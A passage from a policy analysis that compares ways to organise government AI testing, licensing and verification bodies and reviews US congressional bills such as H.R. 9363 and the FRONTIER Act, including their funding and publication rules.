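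The premise seems false for four complete laboratories but true for bodies that work from someone else's test results. A licensing office needs people who can read a test report critically, and a review board needs a few investigators and the right to see the records, but neither has to repeat every test. This supports separating testing from deciding and reviewing much more strongly than it supports building a laboratory for each of the four jobs.

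### Four designs

The table compares four ways of organising the work. The second column covers a developer's claims about its model, and the third covers a state's compliance with an international agreement.

| Design | Developer's claims | State's compliance | Gating | Threat assessment | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institute with internal walls | Good, if it publishes its terms of access | Poor, since a rival can't inspect the walls | Possible, but developers may be less candid | Good | Fragile, since ministers can stop publication |
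| Tester separate from decider | Good | No improvement | Good, if courts can review decisions | Good, if results reach the security agencies | Better, since the tester has no decision to defend |
| Classified branch and public branch | Good | No improvement | Unclear whose evidence counts | Good | Better, unless the classified branch knows of a danger and can't say so |
| National tester with international verifier | No improvement | Much the best | No improvement | Good | No improvement |

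Separating the jobs within one institute costs the least and keeps the experts together. A team that assesses threats could have its own manager, computers and records, while another team wrote public reports under rules fixed in advance. But this separation has limits. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff had their own director for over a decade, yet the commissioners above that director could still decide what to suppress. The separation would be more convincing if a law gave the head of public reporting a fixed term and the right to publish without the institute director's approval.

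Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for separating testers from deciders, though their testers would be private bodies. Testers' findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on them. Legislators would define which systems need testing, and a separate oversight body would license the testers and punish poor work. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, but an independent committee would choose the tester for each job, and the tester's pay would not depend on its findings.

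This scheme deals well with conflicts of interest but does less to reassure the public. Regulators would get the full findings, while the public would get a statement of assurance and anonymous, aggregated findings. A parent who wanted to know about a particular model would have to rely largely on the statement. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the bodies in the scheme do not yet exist, which again raises the problem of finding enough experts.

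Britain already has a classified branch and a public branch for computer security. The National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice and helps victims of attacks, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so its staff can base public warnings on secret knowledge. Companies seem to find these warnings useful because they mostly want to know what to fix. The same arrangement would be less suitable for reassuring the public about AI models, because an intelligence agency would ultimately control what the public branch could say. A public branch outside the agency could speak more freely but would have less information.

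Of the four designs, only an international verifier addresses agreements between rivals. A Hoover Institution plan (2024) includes an international organisation for AI security that would begin as a coalition, with a small inner circle for defence and a larger circle of producers, suppliers and national institutes. Starting with a coalition makes sense for threat assessment among friendly states. But a rival outside the coalition would have little reason to trust its inspectors, so the verifier would need staff who answered to neither side, as in nuclear inspection. National institutes would still do everything else, including the jobs that conflict with one another.

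A government can combine these designs, and the first two probably go together best. One laboratory with strict separation between its teams could supply evidence to a separate licensing office, and an independent board could investigate accidents and check the laboratory's published reports against its records.

### The bills in Congress

The US centre does not yet have a basis in statute, and the bill that has made the most progress would keep almost everything in one body. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none.

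The House Science Committee based its vote on the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The centre would have no regulatory power. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, run classified and unclassified tests, assess models from the United States and foreign adversaries, and support American leadership in AI. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre could work with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries, so it couldn't easily help to verify an agreement with China.

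Under the bill, the director "may" release an assessment, but the commerce secretary would have to send Congress a comparison of American and adversary models every year, along with an account of new capabilities that could affect national security. The bill doesn't require anyone to report how many tests the centre ran or how many results it published. This comes close to recreating the example with the ten weeks of staff time, because Congress would check one kind of work every year and leave the other to the director's discretion. The 16 June version would have required the centre to publish its standards and guidelines, but the substitute dropped that duty too.

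The bill tries to protect developers' candour. The centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. This protection resembles the rule that keeps accident reports out of lawsuits, but it is broader. It is unclear whether it covers a score that the centre obtained by testing an unreleased model, because the centre produced the score but the developer supplied the model. If it does, developers could block the publication of bad results, and a gatekeeper could not act on them. If it covers only documents and the model itself, the centre could publish the score, but developers might share less.

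Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, have a narrower bill in the Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would make the centre mainly a developer of voluntary standards and good testing practice. Only the centre and the company could see material that the company had marked confidential, though the centre could share combined findings that did not identify anyone. That would reassure a company worried about the NSA or the commerce secretary, but it would stop the centre from passing on the details a threat analyst needs. A separate programme, run by NIST and the Department of Energy, would build sites for testing AI systems. It could use classified sites at the national laboratories for work on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Of the four designs, the bill is closest to the one with a public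 branch and a classified branch, although it doesn't use those terms.

In July, Obernolte also introduced the main proposal for separating the tester from the decider, the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how it would work. Developers with annual revenue in the billions and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would each have to retain a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then restrict the model, including its use inside the company, by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a final one lasting up to 90. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the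 order, and could then go to court.

These limits would be a large improvement on June's export controls, which came with no details for Anthropic and no end date. The Act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason could presumably still use export controls.

The Act separates the roles less fully than it appears to. Developers would hire their own verifiers, which creates the conflict of interest that Kalkar and colleagues' common fund is meant to avoid. Annual reports by the Government Accountability Office on the verifiers' independence should help. The verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which goes well beyond measurement and is arguably a decision for an elected government. Finally, a new under secretary,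 appointed by the commerce secretary, would license the verifiers. A verifier might hesitate to contradict a secretary whose appointee could revoke its licence.

The main practical objection to separation is that the new office might lack the staff and money to do its work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill as introduced, points out that one line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post. The bill gave the office 180 days to write the main rules but provided no budget or special hiring powers, and it didn't mention CAISI. The sponsors' earlier version, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, would have established CAISI in law and put it in charge of most of this work. According to the same critique, that draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical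 experts. When the sponsors separated the new regulator from the existing testers, they gave up the experts and the money.

An older proposal would combine testing and approval in one department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems before developers could release them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes the department's supercomputers and its experience in national security research. It also says critics will probably ask why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should approve products. The department's history gives them some reason to object, since it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role and regulated its own weapons plants for years.

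Funding is unsettled even for the bill with unanimous support. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte himself called that "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the limit of 15 specially paid technical experts, an average of fewer than four for each of the four jobs.

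These bills have little time left. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Any that are not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take the majority, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). That need not hurt the bills with Democratic sponsors, but new committee leaders may well have different priorities.

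If its sponsors have to reintroduce H.R. 9363, they could fix much of the publication problem without creating a new agency. They could require a short public summary of every completed assessment, with narrow exceptions that an outside reviewer would check, and have the centre report to Congress each year how often it used those exceptions.
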